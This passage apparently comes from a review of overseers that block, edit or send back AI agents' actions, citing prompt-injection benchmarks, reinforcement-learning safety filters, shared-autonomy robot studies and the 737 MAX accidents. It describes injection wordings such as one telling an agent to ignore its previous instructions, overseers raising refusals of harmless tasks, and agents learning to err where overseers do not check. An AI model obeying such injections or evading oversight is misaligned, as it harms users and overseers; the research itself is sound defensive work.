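The averages combine attacks with very different success rates. One wording told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. It succeeded against Tri-Guard in 19.6% of cases when placed in the user's request, averaged over the four agents. The other wording first claimed that the task was already complete, and it succeeded in 6.5%. The added claim may have made the attack easier to spot.

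Agents also differed in how much they gained. When tool results contained attacks, Qwen3-32B completed 1.6% of tasks alone and 61.6% with Tri-Guard. GPT-5.1 improved only from 70.4% to 72.8%, although successful attacks on it fell from 27.4% to 11.4%. An agent that already stays on task under attack has less to gain from feedback, at least in completed tasks.

Tri-Guard sent the agent's plan back for an update in 1,885 of 12,075 rounds. One more round settled 93.4% of these cases, a second settled another 4.1%, and the remaining 2.5% reached the limit. A case counted as settled whether Tri-Guard approved the new plan or refused it, so the 93.4% may include plans the agent failed to fix.

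Tri-Guard also made the agents refuse more harmless tasks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark with separate sets of harmful and harmless tasks, it raised the four agents' average refusal rate on the harmless set from 1.6% to 15.6%. But it also lowered their average score for completing harmful tasks from 47.8 to 13.1 out of 100.

### Feedback with reasons

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared giving an agent feedback with ending its task. Its overseer, TS-Guard, judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed tool call is connected to an attack, and how safe the call is. In one setup, the agent received these judgements with a brief explanation and could try something else. In the other, TS-Guard worked inside LlamaFirewall, which ends the task when it detects an attack. The table gives the results for a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security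 Bench. The attacks in the TRIAD test also came from Agent Security Bench.

| Test | Response to danger | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| AgentDojo | End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| AgentDojo | Send feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Security Bench, attack in request | None | 82.3% | 12.5% |
| Security Bench, attack in request | End the task | 5.5% | 2.8% |
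| Security Bench, attack in request | Send feedback | 6.8% | 18.9% |
| Security Bench, attack in tool result | None | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Security Bench, attack in tool result | End the task | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| Security Bench, attack in tool result | Send feedback | 6.2% | 49.0% |

Feedback let through slightly more attacks in every test, but it also allowed agents to complete more of the users' tasks, though the gain was small in the last test. LlamaFirewall also screens the agent's input with a second detector, which may explain why some tasks weren't completed when it was used.

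Mou and colleagues also tested how much feedback the agent needs, using a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-14B, and attacks placed in tool results. Without an overseer, 86.5% of attacks succeeded. When the agent received only a safety rating of its proposed call, 26.0% succeeded, and the agent completed 52.5% of users' tasks, about as many as with no overseer. When it received the full analysis, 7.0% of attacks succeeded and it completed 58.1% of tasks. An agent given only the rating has to guess what to change in an unsafe call. Mou and colleagues note that even with the full analysis, agents sometimes don't take the feedback into account.

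Sun and colleagues got much worse results from ToolSafe in their own test. When tool results contained attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 36.4% of tasks alone and 10.2% with ToolSafe. This may be partly because ToolSafe expects the agent to write its tool calls as plain text in a fixed format. GPT-5.1 departed from this format so often that Sun and colleagues left it out of the comparison. But Gemini still completed only 13.2% of tasks when they put TS-Guard into TRIAD, which doesn't use that format, so TS-Guard's judgements probably contributed too. Each team's system did well in its own test, and an independent comparison would be more informative than either team's results.

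### Dangers the overseer doesn't see

Injected instructions are a fairly easy case for feedback, because the overseer can point to a sentence that didn't come from the user. *OSGuard* includes a test with no attacker. The researchers took 40 ordinary desktop tasks and built 45 versions in which a tempting shortcut does damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds history from other websites. Deleting all of it would fulfil the request but also destroy records the user hadn't asked to delete.

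Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the overseer. After a refusal, the agent received feedback and could try again up to two times.

| Outcome of the 45 tasks | No overseer | With overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed with damage | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after the retries | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The overseer turned one damaging run into a safe one. It also stopped one damaging run and one that had been safe without the overseer. With so few tasks, these changes could easily be due to chance.

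The overseer's weak point was detecting problems. In a separate test on single actions, it classified 79.9% correctly overall, but only half of those taken from the modified tasks. An overseer that doesn't flag deleting the whole browser history as a problem will neither send the command back with feedback nor rewrite it, so detection failures count equally against both methods.

### Who should write the new command

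When the overseer does see the danger, whether it or the agent should write the new command usually depends on which knows more about the part that has to change. In the full-disk example, the overseer may know just that the archive contains the only backups, which is enough to give useful feedback. To write the replacement itself, it would also have to know where the logs are and whether anyone still needs them, which the agent may have found out while exploring the server.

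Rewriting a command can help when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't. If an agent addresses an invoice to the wrong one of two customers called Anna Schmidt, a reviewer who recognises the mistake can correct the address, while the agent might have no way of finding the right one. But rewriting requires more confidence about what the principal wants than asking the agent for a revision, and it makes the overseer an author of the command, which can matter legally.

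An attack also affects whether the overseer should rewrite a command or send it back. When an agent revises its plan, the attacker's text is still in its context, and Sun and colleagues point out that the overseer can't simply remove it. An overseer that wrote a new command from the user's request alone would avoid this influence. Tri-Guard wouldn't, because it reads the same history as the agent.

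Rewriting a command is generally faster than sending it back. Sankar and colleagues' policy checker usually needs only milliseconds to repair a call. In TRIAD, with Qwen3-32B as the agent, the average step went from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, and the slowest took 27.5. Every call has to wait for Tri-Guard's verdict, even if it needs no revision. A 20-step task would take about 100 seconds longer, which matters a great deal if the database will crash within the minute but hardly at all if the disk has a week's space left.

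A new command also needs a check, whoever wrote it. TRIAD and *OSGuard* check each revision before it can run. LangChain's software executes a reviewer's edit directly, so a typing mistake can reach the server. If a reviewer typing `rm -rf archive/logs` accidentally put a space before the slash, the command would delete the entire archive and a separate folder called `/logs`. An edit automaton can't make this kind of mistake, because soundness covers the actions it inserts as well as the program's own. Other overseers could get some of the same protection by checking their edits the way they check the agent's actions.

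Each retry gives the overseer another chance to approve an unsafe command by mistake. Suppose an overseer wrongly approves 5% of unsafe commands, and the agent proposes three in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that the overseer approves at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Useful feedback should lower that risk by making the agent's later proposals less likely to be unsafe. A cap on retries limits the risk when feedback doesn't help.

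An overseer can also combine the two methods by refusing a command and suggesting another. Anthropic's toolkit offers reviewers this option, and Tri-Guard is instructed to suggest an alternative if the agent can still complete the task safely. In the full-disk example, the overseer could explain that the archive holds the only backups and suggest `rm -rf archive/logs`. If the agent has noticed that a running program still writes to one of those logs, it can leave that file out, and the overseer checks the revised command before it runs.

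## Training an agent whose actions are corrected

An overseer's correction changes what happens in the current task. During training, it also changes what the agent learns, and therefore how it will act later, perhaps with no overseer present.

Most research on training agents whose actions are corrected concerns robots trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

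The vehicle from the section on safety filters is now 2 metres from the wall. The agent proposes 6 metres per second but the filter allows only 2, so half a second later the vehicle is 1 metre from the wall and undamaged. If the algorithm credits this result to the proposal, the agent learns that 6 metres per second works well here. Any other proposed speed above 2 would have led to the same result, so the agent gets no reason to prefer a safe speed to a dangerous one.

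### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compare three ways to guarantee safety during training. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which can be chosen at random or by a fallback policy. Projection is their term for editing an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

Masking is simple when the agent picks from a short list of actions. Suppose turning left would cause a crash, and the agent's policy gives left a probability of 50%, straight 30% and right 20%. The mask sets left to zero and scales up the others, so straight gets 60% and right gets 40%.

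For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scale the full range down to the safe one. If the agent can steer anywhere between −30 and 30 degrees but only −10 to 10 is safe, a choice of 15 degrees becomes 5. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, so if everything from −30 to 10 degrees were safe, the agent could still use only −10 to 10.

### Four ways to record a corrected step

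The learning algorithm uses records that each contain a starting state, an action, the next state and a reward. When the proposed and executed actions differ, the designer must decide which one to record. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options.

In the vehicle example, suppose the agent earns 1 point for each metre it covers and the designer sets a 3-point penalty for a correction. All four options store the same starting state (2 metres from the wall) and the same next state (1 metre from it).

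| Option | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 6 m/s (proposed) | 1 |
| Adaption penalty | 6 m/s (proposed) | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Safe action | 2 m/s (executed) | 1 |
| Both | 6 m/s in one record, 2 m/s in another | −2 and 1 |

The naive record causes the problem described above. The penalty solves it by making 6 metres per second worse than 2, which the filter would have allowed. The safe-action record is accurate, since the vehicle drove at 2 metres per second, but the agent's policy didn't choose that speed. This matters for on-policy algorithms, which assume that their data come from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions that something else chose.

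### Results on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested these methods in two simulations. In one, the agent had to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, it had to keep a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. The researchers used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds.

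Replacement, projection and masking kept every run safe, while agents without protection violated the safety limits even after training had converged. On the drone task with naive records, agents trained with replacement earned more reward on average than those trained with projection or masking, and relied less on the safety mechanism.

The adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Agents trained this way outperformed the average unprotected agent. Safe-action records helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because replacement actions tend to be further than projected ones from what the policy would have chosen.

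The recording method could matter a lot for a single algorithm. In one pendulum test, the researchers combined projection with a version of PPO, an on-policy algorithm. After training on safe-action records, the agent still needed corrections in 28% of steps, compared with 3% with naive records and 0% with the penalty.

### Projection and the edge of the safe set

Projection also tends to leave the machine in a state with few safe options, because the nearest safe action to an unsafe proposal usually lies on the border of what is allowed.

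Suppose the vehicle is 4 metres from the wall, can stop instantly, and may use any speed that doesn't take it through the wall in the next half second. The agent proposes 10 metres per second. Projection reduces this to 8, which brings the vehicle to the wall, where it can no longer move forward. A random safe speed between 0 and 8 would on average leave it 2 metres away, where it could still travel at up to 4 metres per second.

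Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where the set of safe actions became very small after a few unsafe proposals in a row. Small numerical errors could then make an action unsafe or leave the filter without a solution. The agent also gets a disproportionate share of its experience at the border of the safe set, because projection sends every unsafe proposal there. The researchers suggest projecting to a point inside the safe set instead, at a distance from the border that the system could learn.

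### How far the benchmark generalises

The pendulum has two state variables and the drone has six, and Krasowski and colleagues had a model of each that covered every possible disturbance. They think the results will probably apply to real machines, since engineers often describe those with simple models too. But they say that stronger claims need harder benchmarks, and that the choice of replacement action may matter more on complex tasks.

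Both tasks also reward the agent for staying near a balance point in the middle of the safe set, so safety and good performance mostly require the same behaviour. By contrast, a delivery robot in a crowded corridor has to pass close to obstacles to reach its destination.

The advantage of random replacement is especially unlikely to carry over to software. A random safe push on a pendulum lasts a fraction of a second, and the agent can make up for it with its next push. A random permitted command on a company's server would rarely help with the task and might take hours to undo. The finding about penalties is more relevant, because an overseer of software could also lower an agent's reward whenever the overseer steps in.

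### What happens when the filter goes away

Under ideal conditions, training behind a filter does not lower an agent's long-run performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained behind a last-resort filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the filter uses the exact safe set, the learning algorithm converges, and the same filter stays on after training. In tests with a simulated car, agents trained behind a filter that checked actions by simulating ahead never broke the safety rules and ended up performing at least as well as agents trained without a filter.

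The proof covers the agent and filter together, so the agent may still propose dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already warned that a policy trained this way may still contain unsafe actions and that the filter must therefore stay on.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much agents come to rely on the safety filter. A simulated drone could score up to 250 for staying on a figure-eight path. Part of the path lay just outside the permitted area, so the drone could score higher by ignoring the limits. The researchers penalized larger corrections more heavily and varied the weight of the penalty.

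| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |

With the lower penalty, the agent had the best score of all with the filter on but could barely follow the path without it. A penalty ten times higher removed this dependence with almost no loss in score. But the score measures only how well the drone follows the path. Without the filter, every agent still broke the safety limits, though a higher penalty reduced the violations.

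Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found an even stronger effect when several robots shared a space. In their hardest setting, three simulated robots had to swap sides of an arena with four obstacles in the middle. These are the results once the researchers had removed the filter:

| Training behind the filter | Runs with a collision | Robots that reached their goal |
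|---|---|---|
| No further measures | 98.3% | 100% |
| Penalties for corrections and for nearing the limits | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| Learning from executed actions and imitating the filter near collisions | 0% | 93.4% |

Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons for the collisions. The algorithm can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the agent never learns how to get out of one.

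Learning only from executed actions addresses the overvaluing. To fill the gap in the agent's experience, the researchers made up states in which robots were about to collide, recorded the filter's action in each, and trained the policy to imitate those actions. The imitation helped more as the space became more crowded. When they ran the three-robot policies with sixteen robots, the policy trained without imitation had a collision in every run, while the policy trained with it had one in 7% of runs.

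Removing the filter gradually is less effective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes agents whose filter was active less and less often during training. They broke the safety rules much less than agents that had never had a filter, but still broke them sometimes.

Designers who intend to keep the filter after training can let the agent rely on it to some extent. *FAITH* (2026) describes a robot policy that gets no penalty for unsafe proposals and adapts to the filter only because interventions affect how well it does the task. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports that policies trained and used with the same filter learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. But the filter becomes a single point of failure. If it crashes or misses a danger, the agent may have learned nothing that would prevent an accident.

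### What penalties can teach

Penalizing an agent for corrections makes it rely on them less, but can also make it too cautious. In the three-robot test, penalties more than halved the share of runs with a collision, but the robots rarely reached their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the penalties discouraged robots from approaching any obstacle or other robot, which every route through a crowded crossing requires.

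A poorly timed penalty can also mislead the agent. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares agents trained to play a two-player version of the game Snake. Some trained with a filter that deducted 100 points for every action it blocked. When all the agents later played without a filter, those that had trained without one did best, possibly because they learned directly from the moves that caused a crash, while the filter penalised earlier moves that only might lead to one.

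A more serious risk is that the agent learns what the overseer reacts to instead of what is dangerous. Suppose an overseer penalises an agent for deleting backups but recognises them only by the folder name "backup". The agent can avoid every penalty by leaving those folders alone, and still delete the backups in "archive". It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because training never penalised that deletion. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an agent's response to modification depends on its learning algorithm. Some algorithms learn as if nobody had modified the agent's actions, while others learn to avoid modifications that reduce the agent's reward.

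A falling intervention rate may therefore mean either that the agent has become safer or that it now makes its mistakes where the overseer doesn't check. To tell which, developers have to measure the harm itself. For example, they could let the agent finish its clean-up on a copy of the company's server and then try to restore the customer database.

### People correcting a robot's policy

A person can also correct a robot while it learns. In imitation learning, the robot trains on examples of a person doing the task. These examples rarely show how to recover from the robot's mistakes, so researchers let the robot try the task, have a person step in when it goes wrong, and add the corrections to the training data. In HG-DAgger, a common version of this method, the person takes full control during each correction.

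*BlenDAgger* tests whether blending works better. While the person corrects the robot, it executes a mixture of the person's command and its own, and later trains on that mixture. The system weights the two commands separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a person who is only lifting the arm doesn't also have to control its angle. On average, the two commands had about equal weight during corrections.

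The researchers compared the methods on two tasks with a real robot arm and three in simulation. Each robot started with a policy trained on 45 or 50 demonstrations, then went through five rounds of corrections and retraining. Two of the researchers provided the corrections. The table shows how often the robots then succeeded on their own.

| Task | Full takeover | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Scoop almonds into a bag (real) | 15% | 50% |
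| Put a can in a cupboard (real) | 40% | 70% |
| Prepare coffee (simulated) | 19% | 27% |
| Thaw food in a microwave (simulated) | 5% | 12% |
| Move an object to a cabinet (simulated) | About 90% | About 90% |

The real-world percentages come from only 20 attempts each, so the almond result was 10 successes against 3. The researchers suggest blending helped because the corrections stayed closer to movements the robot had already learned. The robot's movements also changed less abruptly when a correction began or ended.

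Blending at all mattered more than the exact blending rule. After three rounds on the coffee task, the success rate was 5% with full takeover, 15% with a fixed equal blend, and 27% with the adjustable blend. The robot typically took 0.2 seconds to follow a correction closely with the adjustable blend, and more than a second with the fixed blend.

Fourteen people with little robotics experience also tried both methods on the real robot. They finished the tasks faster with blending and spent less time correcting, but the study found no clear difference in how demanding they considered the work. Policies trained on their corrections did better with blending in three of four comparisons, though the gains were smaller than with the researchers' corrections. On the almond task, full takeover by these beginners reduced the robot's success rate to zero.

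In this study, training on the mixture worked better than training only on the person's share of the command, although the mixture seems a risky way to teach safety because it still contains part of the robot's mistake. The study measured task success, not accidents, and a half-corrected movement in these tasks usually slowed recovery. The result may not hold where a half-corrected action is itself dangerous, such as steering between two safe paths into an obstacle.

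### Language-model agents

There is little evidence on language-model agents that train with a guardrail in the loop. Recent studies mostly improve the overseer and leave the agent as it is. Pandya and colleagues and Sun and colleagues trained only their overseers, and the test in *OSGuard* used existing models for both the overseer and the agent. *StepGuard* (2026) describes another trained overseer, whose training corrects for any gap in accuracy between safe and unsafe actions. These studies show how feedback changes an agent's behaviour during a task, but not what the agent would learn from thousands of corrected tasks.

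The robotics results suggest what could go wrong. In the full-disk example, suppose an agent in training proposes `rm -rf archive` and the overseer runs `rm -rf archive/logs` instead. This frees disk space and preserves the backups, so the agent earns its reward. Training on a naive record would then teach the model to delete the whole archive. Training on a safe-action record would reward the right command, but the model didn't write it, which could cause problems for an on-policy algorithm.

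Returning the command for revision avoids this mismatch, because the agent itself writes the command that finally runs. But if the reward depends only on the final result, the agent loses no reward for a reckless first proposal and may learn to leave the checking to the overseer. A small penalty for each returned command would discourage this. It would also penalise the agent for the overseer's false alarms, so developers would need to know how often those occur before setting the size of the penalty.

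## When the overseer misreads intent

An overseer that edits or replaces an action relies on its estimate of the principal's goal and its understanding of the situation. It may misunderstand the situation even when it has the goal right. It may also choose the wrong goal from a list of candidates that includes the right one, or the right goal may not be on its list.

Suppose a legal settlement requires the company in the full-disk example to erase all its customer records, including backups, by the end of the month. The administrator tells the agent to "clear out the archive folder" without saying why. The first and last rows below show two ways to misread that instruction. The middle row returns to the original task of freeing disk space.

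| Error | What happens on the server |
|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The overseer knows that companies sometimes erase data for legal reasons, but decides that the administrator probably wants disk space. It spares the backups. |
| Wrong picture of the situation | The administrator really does want disk space. An outdated inventory lists a second copy of the backups, so the overseer lets the agent delete the only one. |
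| Missing goal | The overseer considers only two reasons for the instruction, freeing space and tidying up. Both are compatible with keeping the backups, so it spares them. |

These errors need different remedies. More evidence about the administrator's wishes can correct a wrong choice of goal but not an outdated inventory. If the true goal isn't on the list, more evidence may only move the overseer from one wrong goal to another.

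### What a wrong goal costs

In a 2012 study, Dragan and Srinivasa measured the effect of misreading a person's goal. Eight students steered a robot's arm with their own movements to grasp the farther of two objects on a table.

The researchers decided in advance whether the robot would predict correctly. In the "right" condition, the robot's own policy moved straight toward the farther object. In the "wrong" condition, it moved toward whichever object was closest to the person's current position, which at first was the wrong one. The researchers also moved the target to make the task easy or hard.

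The robot helped in one of two modes, both based on this score:

confidence = max(0, 1 − distance / *D*)

The distance is measured from the person's current position to the object the robot has predicted, and *D* is a constant. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence up to a limit, so the person never lost control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Because confidence depends only on distance, it can be high for the wrong object. When a person reaches past a nearer object to get to another, the robot's confidence in the nearer one rises on the way.

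Everyone first practised without help, then did all four tasks in both modes.

| Task | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, right prediction | About equal | Opinions split |
| Hard, right prediction | Aggressive, for every participant | Aggressive, for every participant |
| Easy, wrong prediction | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, wrong prediction | Timid | Timid |

Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer on average when the prediction was wrong. Since tasks averaged about 28 seconds overall, a wrong prediction roughly tripled the time, from around 13 seconds to around 43. Making the task hard added less time (22.9 seconds). Aggressive help did worst when the prediction was wrong.

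Participants said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode once they had seen the robot make a mistake. They also couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was heading for the right object. When the prediction was wrong on the hard task, some disliked aggressive help more strongly than you would expect from their times.

The study had only eight students, and its findings about trust come from comments, not a measurement. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but the robot predicted wrongly in half the tasks, and aggressive help might well have been faster if the robot had rarely been wrong. The more useful result is that the aggressive mode was the best choice on a hard task when the prediction was right and the worst when it was wrong.

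### Searching for layouts that fail

A study with volunteers can cover only a few arrangements of objects. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used a computer to search thousands of arrangements for failures of hindsight optimisation, the method that starts helping before it has settled on one goal.

Each scenario consisted of the positions of two bottles on a table and a path for a simulated user. The path led straight to one bottle, but the search could shift each of five points along it sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The simulation ended when the robot reached the right bottle or after 10 seconds.

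The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts scenarios into a grid. One axis is the distance between the bottles, and the other is how far the user strays from a straight line. Each cell keeps the slowest scenario found so far for that combination. The search works as follows:

1. Simulate 100 random scenarios and put each in its cell.
2. Pick a stored scenario at random and change it slightly.
3. Simulate the new scenario and find its cell.
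4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it took longer than the scenario already there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the total reaches 10,000 scenarios.

The grid makes the algorithm look for failures among good users as well as bad ones. A search for the single worst case would tend to find something unrealistic, such as a user who always steers the wrong way. The algorithm filled 63% of the cells, compared with 48% for random sampling, whose scenarios clustered around average distances and errors.

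The robot pursued the wrong bottle in two kinds of layout. In one, the bottles stood close together and the user steered inaccurately. In the other, one bottle stood just behind the other and the user wanted the one at the back. The robot stopped at the front bottle even when the user steered almost perfectly.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this failure to two features of the software. The first was the cost function, which the robot uses both to plan and to infer the user's goal. The cost for each bottle stayed constant until the robot's hand came within a certain distance, then fell. As the hand approached the front bottle on its way to the back one, the cost for the front bottle dropped, and the robot assigned a probability of almost 1 to the user wanting that bottle.

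The second was that the robot moved by adding the user's command to its own. The simulated user pushed more gently as the hand neared the next point on the path, so the two commands could cancel out. If the user pushes forward at 3 centimetres per second and the robot pulls back towards the front bottle at the same speed, the hand stays where it is.

A user who pushed as hard as possible could free the robot, but would have to fight it. The robot reached the right bottle in both examples once the researchers removed the falling part of the cost function. They reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a joystick, so the failures were not just a product of the simulator.

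*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a later search with improved algorithms. When the objects were far enough apart, the robot always reached the goal in time, however noisy the user's input was. At shorter distances, the search found layouts that failed even with a nearly perfect user. The team used failures like these to redesign the robot's cost function.

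The searches show which failures are possible but don't measure how common they are, because the algorithms look for the worst case in every cell. The simulated user also followed a fixed rule, but a person whose robot had stopped at the wrong bottle would probably push harder.

An agent that intends to erase an archive might delete the logs first and the backups second. After the first command, its behaviour looks exactly like an attempt to free disk space. An overseer that concludes too early that this is the agent's goal will take the second command for a mistake.

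### When the true goal is not on the list

In both experiments, the object the user wanted was among the robot's known objects. In the test by Belsare and colleagues, it was missing from the list-based assistant's known objects, and the assistant kept steering towards the objects on its list. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) explains why such an assistant can assign a probability close to one to a wrong goal.

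An assistant usually calculates how likely the user's movements would be under each known goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the only known goals are green and purple, and both were equally likely at the start. The user's path so far would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if they wanted green and 1 in 100,000 if they wanted purple. The assistant now assigns green a probability of about 99%, because the path is 100 times as likely under green as under purple.

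But the path is also unlikely for a user heading to green. For a user heading to a red goal, it might have a probability of 1 in 10. With red on the list, the assistant's estimate for green would fall to about 1%. Without red, the scaling hides the poor fit, and a rule that gives the robot more control as the estimate for green rises would give it nearly full control.

Zurek and colleagues therefore measure how well each goal by itself fits the user's path. The excess cost for a goal is the cost of the path so far, plus the cost of the best way to finish from there, minus the cost of the best path from the start. Suppose cost means distance and a cup is 60 centimetres away. If the user moves 20 centimetres and is still 55 centimetres from the cup, the total is 75 and the excess is 15. If the excess is large for every known goal, the user probably wants something else, and the robot gives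 them full control.

The user can then demonstrate the new task so the robot can learn it. This matters because handing back control prevents interference but gives the user no help.

Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm with the system's help. They moved the arm to a goal in the robot's set of goals, moved it to one outside that set, and poured from a cup, a task that was also outside the set. For comparison, they also used the arm without help and with a blending assistant that took more control as the arm neared the assistant's predicted goal.

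On the known goal, both assistants reduced effort and error. On the unknown tasks, people needed significantly less effort and made smaller errors with the new system than with the blending assistant. At that stage, the new system performed about the same as no assistance, as intended. After five demonstrations of each task, it also made pouring easier and more accurate than it was without assistance.

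A wrong correction can look good. In the pouring task, Zurek and colleagues scored how smoothly the arm moved, and the blending assistant appeared to do better than the others, but it had pulled people smoothly to the wrong place, where they couldn't pour.

The method has trouble with very unsteady users, since someone reaching clumsily for a known goal can look like someone reaching for an unknown one. The participants were mostly young men with technical backgrounds, and nobody used a physical arm.

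An overseer built on a language model doesn't need a fixed list of goals, but it can make the same mistake if it considers only the usual reasons for an instruction. It could run a similar test by checking how well its best explanation fits the facts. If the server's disk is half empty, for example, a shortage of space is a poor explanation for clearing out the archive. The overseer should then ask the administrator, even if every other reason it can think of fits worse.

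### The right goal and a wrong picture

Nikolaidis gives a household example of an error about the situation. A robot and a person cook together. The person usually empties a pot of boiling water into the sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. One day the person forgets to empty it. The robot still has the right goal, but the full pot is too heavy for its outstretched arm, so the robot drops it.

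A similar error contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The aircraft had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). An aircraft can stall, meaning its wings lose lift, if the angle between the wings and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too high. When the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and this angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

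MCAS did not estimate what the pilots wanted. Its response would have suited an aircraft with a dangerously high angle of attack, but on both flights the angle only appeared that high because of a faulty sensor.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had installed it the day before, and their test had not revealed the error. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it couldn't detect that their readings differed.

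*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes what followed. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew raised it with switches on the control wheel, but about 5 seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed it down again. The crew briefly extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off. After the crew retracted them again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly towards the end.

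KNKT's account shows how the errors added up. The stabiliser's position is measured in units, and a lower number means more nose-down. The captain had controlled the altitude by keeping the setting above 5. Soon after he handed control to the first officer, MCAS moved it from 5.4 to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further activations lowered it again. Eventually the first officer was pulling on the control column with a force of 103 pounds, but the aircraft kept descending, and everyone on board died.

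The pilots' manual and training did not mention MCAS. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had designed it not to interrupt MCAS. The switches on the control wheel did interrupt MCAS, but using them also reset it, so it could start again. The pilots' repeated nose-up commands were strong evidence that something was wrong, but the system had no way to use that evidence.

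Boeing had assumed that crews would respond correctly within three seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. On flight 610, the captain's control column shook for most of the flight to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving, and the captain turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with a pair of cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the nose went down again, so he turned it off again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. In his written report, the captain listed the conflicting instruments and a warning light, but left out the shaking column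 and the use of the cutout switches. KNKT considered such information critical for the engineers who had to find the fault.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed with 157 people on board. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one, most likely because a bird had struck it, according to the NTSB. The crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the stabiliser was still positioned nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight data suggest that they later turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how opposing MCAS became harder and eventually impossible.

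Boeing had sent all 737 MAX operators information about MCAS four months before the second crash, so a lack of information can't fully explain both accidents. But KNKT concluded that the Lion Air crew would have had a better chance if they had known about MCAS.

Comparing the two sensors could have revealed the problem, which a better estimate of the pilots' intent would not have fixed. For the server with the outdated inventory, the overseer could similarly check that the second copy of the backups exists, and that the database can be restored from it, before letting the agent delete the first.

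### Wrong edits that look like success

In the earlier example of the company that must erase its customer records, the agent proposes `rm -rf archive`, which is exactly what the administrator wants. The overseer assumes the goal is to free disk space and runs `rm -rf archive/logs` instead.

The `rm` command normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent gets the result it expected unless the overseer adds a note, as LangChain's software does by default when a reviewer edits a call. Without a note, the agent reports that it has cleared out the archive. The administrator closes the task, and the company's lawyer tells the court that the records are gone, although the backups still hold all of them.

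If the overseer had blocked the command, the agent would have reported that it couldn't delete the folder. The administrator would have explained about the settlement, and the deletion could have gone ahead the same day.

How easily people notice a wrong blend depends on the task. A wheelchair user feels the chair pull to one side almost at once. But if an office needs all 100 boxes of paper from the earlier example and a blend cuts the order to 60, the order still goes through, and the office may not notice until the delivery arrives.

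| Wrong intervention | When someone is likely to notice | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block the deletion of the archive | When the administrator reads the agent's report | Allow the original command |
| Edit it to spare the backups | At an audit, or when someone opens the folder | Delete the backups, though the deadline may have passed |
| Edit a command so that it deletes too much | When someone needs the missing files | Restore a backup, if one exists |
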